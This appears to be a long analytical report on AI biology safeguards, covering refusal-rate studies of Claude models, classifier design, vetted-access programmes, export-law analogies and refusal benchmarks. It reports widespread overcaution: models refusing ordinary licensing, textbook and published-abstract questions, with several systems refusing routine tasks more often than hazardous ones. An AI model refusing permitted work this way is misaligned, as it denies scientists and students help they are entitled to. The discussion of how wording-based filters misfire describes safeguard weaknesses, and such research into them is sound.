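In July 2026, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, tested Fable 5 on eight sets of biomedical questions. They also tested two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5. They asked each question once and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. On the text questions, the other three models refused at most 0.4 per cent. Fable 5 refused far more:

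| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Questions | Fable 5 refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Suggest diagnoses from a list of symptoms | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Answer questions about tissue images | 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Answer a question using a published paper's abstract | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA | Answer US medical licensing questions | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Answer specialist exam questions | 2,450 | 12.4% |
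| MedXpertQA, images | Answer specialist exam questions with images | 400 | 8.0% |
| VQA-RAD and SLAKE | Answer questions about medical scans | 429 | none |

When Fable 5 answered, it was usually at least as accurate as the other models. It correctly answered 96.6 per cent of the licensing questions it did not refuse, while the others scored between 94.3 and 96.0 per cent on the full set. The refused questions were not especially hard. Of the 258 licensing questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, all three other models answered 215 correctly.

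Step 1 of the licensing exam, which covers the basic science that students learn before they treat patients, accounted for 92.3 per cent of the questions Fable 5 refused but only 45.1 per cent of those it answered. This means Fable 5 refused about 30 per cent of Step 1 questions and 3 per cent of the rest. On the specialist exam with images, it refused about 29 per cent of basic-science questions and 4 per cent of the others. Many of the refused questions on that exam were about subjects close to textbook principles, such as how antibodies are built or how drugs act on receptors.

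The rare-disease refusals are harder to explain. Okonkwo and colleagues had told Fable 5 that it was supporting a specialist physician, so they checked whether this wording caused the refusals. When they asked more plainly, Fable 5 still refused 90.7 per cent of the same cases. They found that refusals were most strongly linked to the type of disease. Fable 5 refused cases of inherited metabolic disorders in children more often than cases of autoimmune diseases in adults.

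That link is less certain than the paper suggests. The paper labels its refusal counts by disease collection as results for the original questions, but they add up to 1,011, which is the total for the reworded questions. The type of disease also did not determine whether Fable 5 refused in individual cases. Of three patients with Marfan syndrome in one collection, it answered for two and refused for the third.

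The researchers could see only the model's replies, and they do not claim to know why it refused. They suggest that either the biology classifier flagged far more than Anthropic had described or the refusals came from an undisclosed safeguard. The first explanation seems more likely, though it differs less from Anthropic's description than they imply, because the company had said that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back. Fable 5 answered five out of six licensing questions, which is perhaps more surprising. The classifier presumably treated most clinical medicine as separate from biology.

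The researchers also found no sign of the promised fallback to Opus 4.8. All 1,945 refusals came back under Fable 5's name, and most of those on the specialist text exam were empty. Anthropic had run Fable 5 in its cybersecurity tests in a mode that blocks answers instead of rerouting them, so the researchers may have used a similar setting. An ordinary user of Anthropic's app might have received an answer from Opus 4.8 to many of the same questions.

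### The August rewrite

Anthropic replaced the biology classifier on 7 August, after the study. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now explain symptoms, interpret laboratory results, help people learn biology and give health professionals more support with clinical tasks. It had refused much the same kinds of question in July, so the study's rates are probably far too high for later versions.

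Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes such work as still barred, but a virologist could get an answer from Opus 5 unless that model's own safeguards blocked it.

Anthropic trains the classifier from a "constitution", a set of written rules that separate allowed from restricted content. For the August version, staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. The announcement lists the main restricted subjects but does not include the rules, so a teacher cannot tell from it whether a lesson on how viruses enter cells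 counts as education or as virology.

Anthropic divides biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless but close to the boundary, and clearly harmless. Its classifier restricts the first two groups. It also restricts the third as a safety margin, because classifiers make mistakes and some users disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. At launch, this margin covered almost all of biology, but the August update narrowed it.

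On its own, narrowing the margin would probably have let more dual-use requests through. Anthropic says the new classifier is also better at telling similar requests apart, which would limit this effect. But it gives no figure for how many dual-use requests the classifier misses, although it had published one for its nuclear classifier. Outsiders can see that the new filter is less disruptive, but they can't tell whether it is as protective as the old one.

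If the mix of questions stayed the same and the new classifier misses little, the 85 per cent figure means that about 85 of every 100 questions the first filter diverted were ones that Anthropic now considers acceptable. Anthropic's later announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, applies the same figure to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. That is a different measure, because the August announcement counted all biology-related fallbacks.

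Anthropic's main justification is that harmless and dangerous biology often overlap. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic says its tests show that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. The assessment shows that dangerous users exist, but state programmes have their own trained scientists, so it is hard to say how much a model would help them.

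Refining the filter before release would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. Anthropic chose to release the model sooner and accept many false positives in biology. These mainly affected biologists, while most of the benefit of the earlier release went to programmers and other users.

### Wider access for vetted life scientists

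Anthropic said that even after the August change, Fable 5 was not usable for professional biology research or drug development. On 27 August, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists at academic and nonprofit institutions. The head of a research group had to verify their position to qualify, but even verified biologists and chemists could use only Opus models for their research.

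Life science professionals who need more can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP), which Anthropic developed with the US government. Those Anthropic has vetted get Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards designed for professional research and development. All the other safeguards stay in place. In June, Anthropic had instead planned to give a small number of biologists Fable 5 with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed.

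Anthropic says the programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. The public versions of those models therefore restrict some biology too, so a scientist diverted from Fable may encounter a second filter.

Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by late August. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, it offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the government to include others in the US and abroad. The technology vendor IntuitionLabs described the LSVP then as invite-only. By November, researchers could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the LSVP, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas.

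Vetted users also accept monitoring. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can check for misuse. Exporters who use a licence exception must keep records for a similar reason, but Anthropic can read the conversations themselves.

How much an unvetted researcher loses by being moved from Mythos to Opus depends on the gap between the models. In laboratory tests, nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed bound to their targets, compared with the 10 to 15 per cent typical in the field. On a later protein-design benchmark, however, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent and Opus 5.5, without its safeguards, scored 82.6 per cent. If the gap is that small for most biology, the move does little to hinder either scientists or dangerous users, and the restrictions on Opus itself would matter more than the fallback.

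To assess the danger, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with expert red teams, automated evaluations and an exercise that paired PhD biologists with AI experts. It concluded that the model was more capable than Mythos 5 but had not reached the next level of risk in its safety policy, so the company kept the same level of protection.

### OpenAI's partial answers and vetted institutions

OpenAI also restricts biology answers, but its published approach puts more weight on how detailed an answer is. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, allows general and educational information about hazardous subjects but not detailed, actionable steps towards serious harm. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completions, which rewards a model for being as helpful as it can while keeping its answer within the safety rules. The model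 can therefore answer part of a dual-use question and leave out the operational detail.

A partial answer from a strong model suits some people better than a full answer from a weaker one. A student who asks how a class of viruses causes disease mostly wants the general explanation and loses little without the missing detail. A partial answer may be useless to a researcher who is asking about that detail, whereas Anthropic's fallback at least attempts the whole question. The partial answer also depends on the model's judgement about which details matter, and a user who does not know the field may not notice a gap unless the model points it out.

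OpenAI, like Anthropic, has a separate route for professionals. Applicants to its trusted access programme for biology must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply for their organisation. They must also have a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission and be willing to supply further documents. The condition about purpose resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's check that a chemical suits its stated use. For example, a vaccine institute could justify a request for help with vaccine design more easily than a company that does no biological research.

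An older scheme, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, offers a less restricted version of the company's services to selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. When selecting institutions, it considers their governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls. These conditions favour established institutions, since an independent biologist or a small college may be just as trustworthy but has less evidence to offer.

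### Open research gets no exemption

Export law and Anthropic's August rules both allow teaching, but they define it differently. The EAR exclude catalogue courses at any level at academic institutions. Anyone can use Fable for education without being enrolled anywhere, but only if the classifier identifies the question as educational. A graduate virology course would qualify under the EAR, but many of its students' questions would probably go to an Opus model instead of Fable.

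The vetting programmes most resemble export licences that allow repeated transfers to named people, since one approval covers many answers. The early restriction of Mythos 5.1 to American organisations also resembles export rules that depend on the destination.

The two systems differ most on research. The two universities in BIS's Marburg virus example need no licence to discuss their work, because they are free to publish it. If one of their scientists had the same discussion with Fable 5, the classifier would probably divert it. A drug company that keeps its results secret would lose the EAR exclusion but could still qualify for the LSVP, because Anthropic's rules do not depend on whether a scientist is willing to publish.

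Fable 5 also refuses some questions about papers that are already public. In the July study, it refused one in five PubMedQA questions, even though each came with the published abstract needed to answer it. The August update has probably reduced that share, but a question about a published toxicology paper can still trigger the classifier. Anthropic's limits on combining findings from several papers also depend mainly on the subject, not on whether the conclusion is new. For example, Fable 5 can probably combine fifty papers on sleep but not fifty on toxicology, even if a chemist asks.

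Advice on a user's own work now depends partly on whether the work is professional. The student whose yeast will not grow has an educational question, which Fable 5 should be able to answer. An employee of a biotechnology firm might have the same problem in a drug development project, but Anthropic still sends questions about drug development to Opus. The correct diagnosis could be the same for both, and neither person is doing anything dangerous.

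Anthropic restricts help with open research because it is concerned about capability, while the export exclusions are largely about secrecy. A model's help with predicting a result or rescuing a failed experiment is just as useful when the sources are public. The gene-therapy test shows that models can already make some predictions that don't appear in any published source. An academic who intends to publish may also need the same technical help as someone planning an attack.

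This reasoning supports restrictions only where the stronger model adds something important. A classifier that works by subject also diverts routine molecular design questions that Opus could answer equally well. Falling back to Opus on those questions protects nobody, though it does little harm if Opus answers them. The serious losses fall on researchers with hard, legitimate problems that the stronger model would help them solve.

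### Private companies as licensing authorities

Private companies now decide which scientists can use some of the best research tools. Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research does not bind Anthropic or OpenAI. If large parts of biology come to depend on these models, a company could set back a laboratory's work by refusing to approve it, as much as a government could by refusing a licence. A laboratory outside the United States may also have to wait longer for approval, however good its safety controls are.

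Anthropic also has its own interests in the field. Its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, and Anthropic's own drug discovery programmes, some of them for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported results the company had obtained partly with Mythos models. At the time, Anthropic was blocking life science research tasks in its most capable model, though it called an access programme for scientists one of its highest priorities.

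None of this shows that Anthropic restricted biology answers to get ahead of other drug developers. It gave safety reasons from the start, and it has shared its work with companies that could become competitors. But it may have to assess applications from rivals to its own programmes, a conflict of interest that a government licensing office would not normally have.

Anthropic argues that the realistic alternatives at launch were worse. It could have withheld Fable 5 from everyone while it improved the filter, or released the model without the restrictions and accepted a risk it considered potentially catastrophic. Scientists blocked by the filter can still use Opus, try another company's model or apply for wider access. The government also takes part in the LSVP, so the decision is not entirely a private company's.

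This is a good defence of the broad launch filter, which lasted only two months. It is a weaker defence of the limits on professional research, because five months after launch scientists still needed separate approval to use the strongest version for biology. Switching companies helps less if the alternatives also require vetting. Government involvement gives the process some public authority, but does not by itself give rejected applicants a reason or a right of appeal.

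The companies could answer much of the objection without loosening their filters. They could publish the criteria for access, set a deadline for decisions and let someone with no stake in their drug programmes hear appeals. The court in *Bernstein* rejected the encryption licensing rule because it lacked similar safeguards. The Constitution does not require private companies to provide them, but a scientist who needs the model for research has much the same reasons to want them as an applicant for an export licence.

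## Benchmarks that sort biology questions by risk

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the broad aims of their biology filters but not the detailed rules, so outsiders have to test the models to find out what they refuse. Researchers usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that they put to many models. To judge whether a refusal is a mistake, they must first decide which questions a model should refuse, and in 2026 they did this in quite different ways.

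### Risk by official list

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses official lists to sort requests by risk. It contains 141 requests for help with computational protein design, in 47 groups of three. The requests in each group describe the same kind of task and differ mainly in the protein they name.

The benign version names a human protein with no security flags in the databases. The borderline version names a protein from an organism that laboratories handle at the second-highest containment level, or that the World Health Organization calls a priority pathogen. The dual-use version names a protein that a public database marks as a toxin, or one from an organism that needs the highest containment level or is on the US select agent list, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins.

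Anyone can check these labels by looking up the organism or protein, without trusting the authors. That is useful because all five work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and write as people who want AI to run research. They stress that a single refusal can stop an automated project.

Researchers put each request to 19 models five times in May 2026. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent. Refusals depended on the type of task as well as the organism. Anthropic's four models refused 84 per cent of requests to design enzymes from harmless human proteins, but only 10 per cent of requests to predict the structure of such proteins. Anthropic's safeguards therefore seem to have responded partly to the kind of help requested, which is not a criterion in the lists.

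### Why a high refusal rate can hide poor discrimination

Weidener and colleagues scored each model with Youden's J, a measure from diagnostic medicine. Here it is the refusal rate on risky prompts minus the refusal rate on benign ones. A model that refuses 80 of 100 risky prompts and 10 of 100 benign ones has a J of 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. A model that refuses every prompt has a J of 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a model that refuses none, because neither distinguishes risky prompts from benign ones.

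Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, came close to this. It had the highest refusal rate of the 19 models and a J of only 0.038. Grok 4.20, from xAI, had the best J despite ranking seventh by refusal rate:

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | J using the lists | Clearly harmful prompts refused | J using clearly harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 100% | 0.970 |
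| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 | 100% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.379 | 10.7% | 0.064 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 100% | 0.234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 96.0% | 0.922 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 100% | 0.085 |

A stricter policy can make a model worse at telling dual-use prompts from benign ones. Claude Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on that. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts as Opus 4.6, and its J was about two-thirds lower.

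The last two columns use a different definition of risk. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts, whose wording they keep private, that ask for practical help with something plainly harmful and mention no medical or defensive purpose. When these prompts define risk, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rises from eighth place to second, while GPT-5.4 Mini falls from fifth to near the bottom. A model's J therefore depends heavily on who decides which prompts are risky.

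The lists are a questionable standard here because RefusalBench's dual-use prompts describe legitimate research. One is a request for help designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a first step towards an antidote. A model that answers it may well be right to do so. J as calculated from the lists measures how closely a model's refusals follow them, which only loosely reflects how well the model recognises danger.

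J also gives the same weight to answering dual-use prompts as to refusing benign ones. Grok 4.20 answered nearly a fifth of the dual-use prompts, while Opus 4.6 answered none but refused a third of the benign ones. A company that feared a catastrophe might reasonably prefer Opus 4.6's errors, and a university laboratory would probably prefer Grok 4.20's.

### Risk by expert judgement

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, relied on specialists instead of lists. They first defined three sets of subjects according to how much harm the information could do, how easily someone could misuse it and how much scientists need it. Fifteen experts with doctorates then wrote 542 prompts. Each prompt went through three rounds of review, and the reviewers had to agree before it was included. The team also looked for gaps in coverage and wrote more prompts to fill them. Each set has its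 own access rule:

| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody except specially vetted safety researchers |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

The rule for the middle set resembles Anthropic's and OpenAI's access programmes for vetted scientists. For the first set, Marshall and colleagues go beyond refusal and recommend that developers remove the material from training data.

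Ten of the 24 themes in the benchmark's Related Biology set are "close to boundary", with six prompts each. They cover general or widely known information on risky topics such as virology, biosafety and the diplomatic history of biological weapons. Marshall and colleagues think a model should always answer these prompts, and included them to show which questions near the boundary are safe.

The permitted set is narrower than export law's exclusion for published information. The experts evidently did not think publication alone made information safe, since removing the most dangerous material from training data would make little sense if none of it were already public. A fact qualifies for the permitted set because it is general, harmless or widely known. This standard is closer to the ITAR's exclusion for commonly taught principles than to the EAR's test of whether the public can get a document.

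Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models between April and July 2026, running each prompt ten times on each model. Refusal rates on the two restricted sets combined ranged from 5.6 to 96.4 per cent. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the permitted prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused most often on the restricted sets and also on the permitted set, where it refused 24 per cent, or about 34 of the 144 prompts. Most of those were close to the boundary, so its errors were less indiscriminate than they might appear from the total.

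There were only ten restricted prompts that every model refused at least seven times out of ten. Most models also answered nearly everything in one restricted theme. Marshall and colleagues call this theme a blind spot, but their experts may instead be stricter than the developers. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because the researchers withhold the theme's name for safety reasons. This uncertainty is the main weakness of expert labels. The researchers acknowledge that the labels involve subjective judgement, and most readers can't see the prompts to form their own view.

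The results also go out of date quickly. When the team retested four models on 2 July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the restricted sets had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2 to 52.3. Their scores on permitted prompts barely changed. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, scores can change from one day to the next, which suggests that companies keep adjusting the filters around their models. A model may therefore answer a question in May and refuse it in July, with no published rule to explain why.

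All the named authors belong to SecureBio, an organisation that works to reduce biological risks and wants developers to adopt a shared minimum standard. Several AI companies and the charitable funders Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving helped pay for the benchmark. The authors report that the funders had no say in the labels or the analysis. Developers have begun to use the benchmark. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes BioTIER results and notes that a high refusal rate does not measure the harm done by refusing legitimate requests.

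### What a list of organisms misses

BioTIER also records which restricted prompts involve an agent on official control lists, so the lists can be compared with the experts' judgments. Only 174 of the 398 restricted prompts involve a listed agent, including 92 of the 149 in the middle set and 82 of the 249 in the most dangerous set. A filter that checked only for listed agents would therefore miss two-thirds of the prompts that the experts thought nobody should get answers to.

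The experts seem to have tried to include each listed agent at least twice, which partly explains these proportions. The proportions don't measure how often real users name a listed agent, but they show that a question can be dangerous without naming any listed organism, for example because it concerns a general method.

Control lists still have advantages over expert judgement. They are public, scientists can check them before starting work, and two people who consult the same list should reach the same answer. An expert panel may classify questions better, but a user cannot look up its decision on a new question. The drawback of a list is that it can leave out a dangerous organism, as the European list did with H7N9 bird flu.

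Under export law, however, control depends on both whether an item is named on a list and whether the information is "required" to develop, produce or use it. RefusalBench takes its names from official lists but has no equivalent of the second test. A company that relied only on names would treat a question about the history of smallpox vaccination like a request for help growing the virus.

The word "required" directs attention to the help an answer gives, which BioTIER's experts tried to judge for each prompt. Judging that help is much harder to automate than finding the name of a virus in a question, because a program needs some understanding of biology to work out what the answer would let someone do.

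### Wording and subject as substitutes for risk

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models have that understanding. It gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks whose hazard is not obvious from the wording. Some of the routine tasks sound alarming, such as one that involves a snake toxin but resembles ordinary antivenom work.

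Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates were 7 to 74 per cent on routine tasks and 1 to 62 per cent on tasks classed as hazardous. Nearly all the combinations refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, so their J, as defined in RefusalBench, would be negative.

Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals depend more on a request's wording than on its biology. They cite a very strong correlation (0.91) between a system's refusal rates on hazardous and routine tasks, but this alone proves little because a generally strict system would refuse more of both. Better evidence is that most refusals came from filters that acted before the model could reason about the task. The researchers wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while the routine ones were full of them, so the test was bound to be hard on any filter that depends on vocabulary.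 The results show that such filters can fail badly, but don't measure how often they fail in ordinary use.

The result is relevant to published information because every routine task comes from the literature. Wintermute and colleagues note that a model refusing one of these tasks applies a stricter standard than the journal that published the work.

Half of the 16 authors work for American Wetware or LatchBio, companies that want AI to be useful in biology. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* says that current refusals "disrupt legitimate work". The company has a commercial reason to emphasise false alarms, although it also criticises models in the benchmark for missing hazards.

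A filter can instead judge a task by its purpose. In a later analysis, LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model's own reasoning about purpose. For example, the model would help to neutralise a virus but not to redesign one. Both requests might name the same organism, so a list of organisms could not separate them.

Labelling questions by subject has a similar weakness. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, July 2026) measured how far ordinary virology overlaps with hazardous biology inside a language model. The model represents each question as 5,120 numbers, and questions it treats as similar have similar numbers. The researchers compared 166 virology questions from a standard academic test with a well-known set of hazardous biology questions. They reduced the numbers for each question to two, so that every question became a point on a map, and drew a boundary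 around 90 per cent of the hazardous ones.

About 43 per cent of the ordinary virology questions (roughly 71 of 166) fell inside that boundary. Suppose the same proportions held for a million virology questions, 100 of them hazardous. A filter that restricted everything inside the boundary would catch 90 hazardous questions and about 430,000 harmless ones. Restricting all of virology would be even worse, because the filter would refuse every harmless question.

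Lee and colleagues then trained the model to refuse hazardous questions in the usual way, and it also refused 97 of the 166 ordinary ones. When they used their own method, which also taught the model the answers it was supposed to withhold, it refused only 33 of them.

The 43 per cent figure comes from one model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A two-dimensional map can also make groups appear to overlap when the full set of numbers would separate them, and the improvement from 97 refusals to 33 suggests that this happened to some extent here. The researchers work for the South Korean company Naver and were promoting their own method, so independent tests would be useful. The measurement is good evidence that "virology" is too broad a label, but it does not rule out a better one.

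### Classifying data before anyone publishes it

Some biological models work directly with genetic or protein sequences and do not hold conversations. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models have no notion of intent and cannot refuse a request, so refusal benchmarks do not apply to them. One alternative is to control the data that developers train them on.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. The levels depend on what a model could learn from the data, and the controls become stricter at each one:

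| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biology | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics behave, such as which species they infect | Proof of identity |
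| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread and cause disease | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known forms | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would run their programs on the data in a secure computing environment and could take away only results that had passed a check.

The rules would apply only to newly created data. A lead scientist would classify a project's data before collecting any, and a committee would review the decision by a fixed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover private laboratories as well as government-funded ones. Classifying data this early would avoid a last-minute intervention like the one in the Dutch case.

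The proposal conflicts with the American exclusion for fundamental research, because the Data Levels would restrict some results to keep them from reaching model developers through publication. If a university accepted those limits, the restricted data might also no longer count as fundamental research, and the university would then have to consider export control.

Bloomfield and colleagues have some evidence that controlling data works. When developers of two biological models left certain virus data out of training, the models performed noticeably worse on tasks involving viruses. But Bloomfield and colleagues describe their levels as hypotheses. The levels are based on the assumption that models need experimental data on how viruses behave to gain the most worrying abilities. Some models already make useful predictions from genetic sequences alone, and if that approach improves enough,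 the levels will need revision.

Their definitions are also less clear than the authors would like. They criticise existing US policy for relying on what scientists "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, because that standard is vague, but they use the same phrase to define their own levels. They propose that an expert board translate the definitions into objective rules about virus families, types of data and quantities. The experts would in effect be writing a control list, but one that describes what the data reveal as well as the organism they come from.

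Any such list would need an exception for emergencies, and Bloomfield and colleagues recommend lifting restrictions on pathogens causing a serious outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, a commentary from the University of Virginia, expresses doubt that restrictions could be lifted quickly enough.

According to the 2026 commentary, scientists shared the virus's genome in January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response, and vaccine developers were using the early data before anyone had declared a pandemic. If the restrictions had been in place then, a committee would have had to lift them while it was still unclear how serious the outbreak was.

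Five of the nine authors had funding from Open Philanthropy, directly or through the research organisation RAND. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also helped to fund BioTIER, so the two proposals are not entirely independent evidence that experts agree. Bloomfield also co-wrote the 2025 proposal to exempt AI safety tests from some export licensing.

### The labels applied to the four kinds of question

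Screening questions against a list of organisms works poorly even for textbook principles. It would flag a question about why some vaccines need boosters if the question named a listed virus, but not if it named no virus. BioTIER would permit both versions, because its open set includes general facts about vaccines.

A filter based on the select agent list would flag any question about Fouchier's published study, even about its conclusions, because the list includes bird flu viruses. BioTIER's categories would probably allow a general account of the findings but restrict the detailed methods, even though *Science* printed them. The Data Levels would not affect the paper, since they cover only new data.

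Experts can also consider the purpose of a literature synthesis when they label prompts. Some of BioTIER's restricted prompts are requests to collect public material and draw practical conclusions from it, while a request for a general comparison of published findings can fall in the open set. A list of organisms would treat the two requests alike if they named the same organism.

Troubleshooting requests show most clearly why the kind of help requested matters more than the organism named. BioTIER's open set includes detailed troubleshooting of ordinary laboratory techniques, so a model should answer a student whose yeast will not grow. Its middle set includes troubleshooting of some work with viruses, which only verified scientists should receive. A filter based on a list of dangerous organisms would also allow the yeast question, but only because yeast is not on the list, and it would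 allow a dangerous request that named no organism.

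## The tests compared, and where the analogy fails

A company deciding what its model should answer could borrow any of eight tests from the cases so far. The table applies each test alone. "Not covered" means that an exclusion does not apply, but export law would still require a licence only if the information were connected to a listed item.

| Test | Textbook principle | One published paper | Synthesis of many sources | Advice on the asker's own work | Can a model apply it in seconds? |
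|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Answer | Answer | Answer if it only organises public facts; unclear if it adds a conclusion | Usually not covered | Often, if it can find the source |
| Fundamental research | Answer | Answer | Answer if the asker is free to publish | Answer if the project is open | No, because it depends on contracts the model cannot see |
| Taught in courses | Answer | Answer if a course covers it | Answer if a course covers it | Answer in a teaching laboratory | Roughly, from the level of the question |
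| Restricted from creation | Answer | Nearly always answer | May refuse, even if every source is public | May refuse | Only with a classifier that approximates secret rules |
| Working product | Answer | Answer, but leave out any usable file | Answer | Answer | Yes |
| Recipient | Depends on the person | Depends on the person | Depends on the person | Depends on the person | Yes, once someone has checked the user's identity |
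| Purpose | Answer unless the user shows hostile intent | Answer unless the user shows hostile intent | Fit the detail to the purpose | Depends on what the work is for | Partly, because it can notice a threat but not a good lie |
| Expert risk tier | Answer | Describe the findings; restrict hazardous methods | Answer general comparisons; restrict practical guidance on dangerous subjects | Answer on ordinary techniques; keep some virus work for vetted users | Yes, if a classifier has learned the experts' judgements |

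Every test that considers content or purpose lets a model explain a textbook principle, unless the user has revealed a plan to hurt someone. The recipient test doesn't consider content, so export law combines it with a control list. The agreement among the other tests is useful because they come from such different disputes. No legal tradition in the table supports a model's refusal to explain how antibodies are built. Yet Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' to decline conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

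The tests differ most on synthesis and tailored advice. Suppose a drug company asks a model to combine fifty papers on a toxin and suggest why its antidote experiment failed. The working-product test allows the whole answer. The fundamental research test protects it only if the company is free to publish. Anthropic's programme for vetted scientists does not require openness. BioTIER's experts would want to know exactly what help the company needed.

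The quickest tests are among the least closely related to harm. A program can check for a printable gun file almost instantly, but that check is little help in judging whether a paragraph of advice is dangerous. Expert tiers partly avoid this problem because specialists make the slow judgments in advance and a classifier imitates them. The classifier will still make mistakes, especially on questions unlike any the experts considered.

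### Whether repeating public facts is harmless

The exclusion for published information rests partly on the argument that controls cannot keep public facts from a determined reader. Repeating those facts could still add danger, because without a model's help a novice might not find an obscure method that a government's chemists could.

When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 4 means insights that few experts could provide. A basic synthesis of the published record, such as a junior specialist might write, scores 1. Combining public facts therefore counts as some help, though merely repeating them does not.

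A scale only defines what would count as help. To find out whether a model helps, researchers have to compare people who have one with people who have only the public record.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model part of the process of producing a virus. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions and no human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

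The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant in the full group.

Some results suggested that the models helped with parts of the work. In the model group, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded in keeping cells alive and growing, against 55.3 per cent in the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in success on this task was statistically significant. The model group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people who used the models more did not do noticeably better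 on the cell task.

Too few people finished the core tasks for the trial to estimate the size of any effect with much precision. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant about 12 per cent of the model group finishing.

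Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit but is also consistent with no benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

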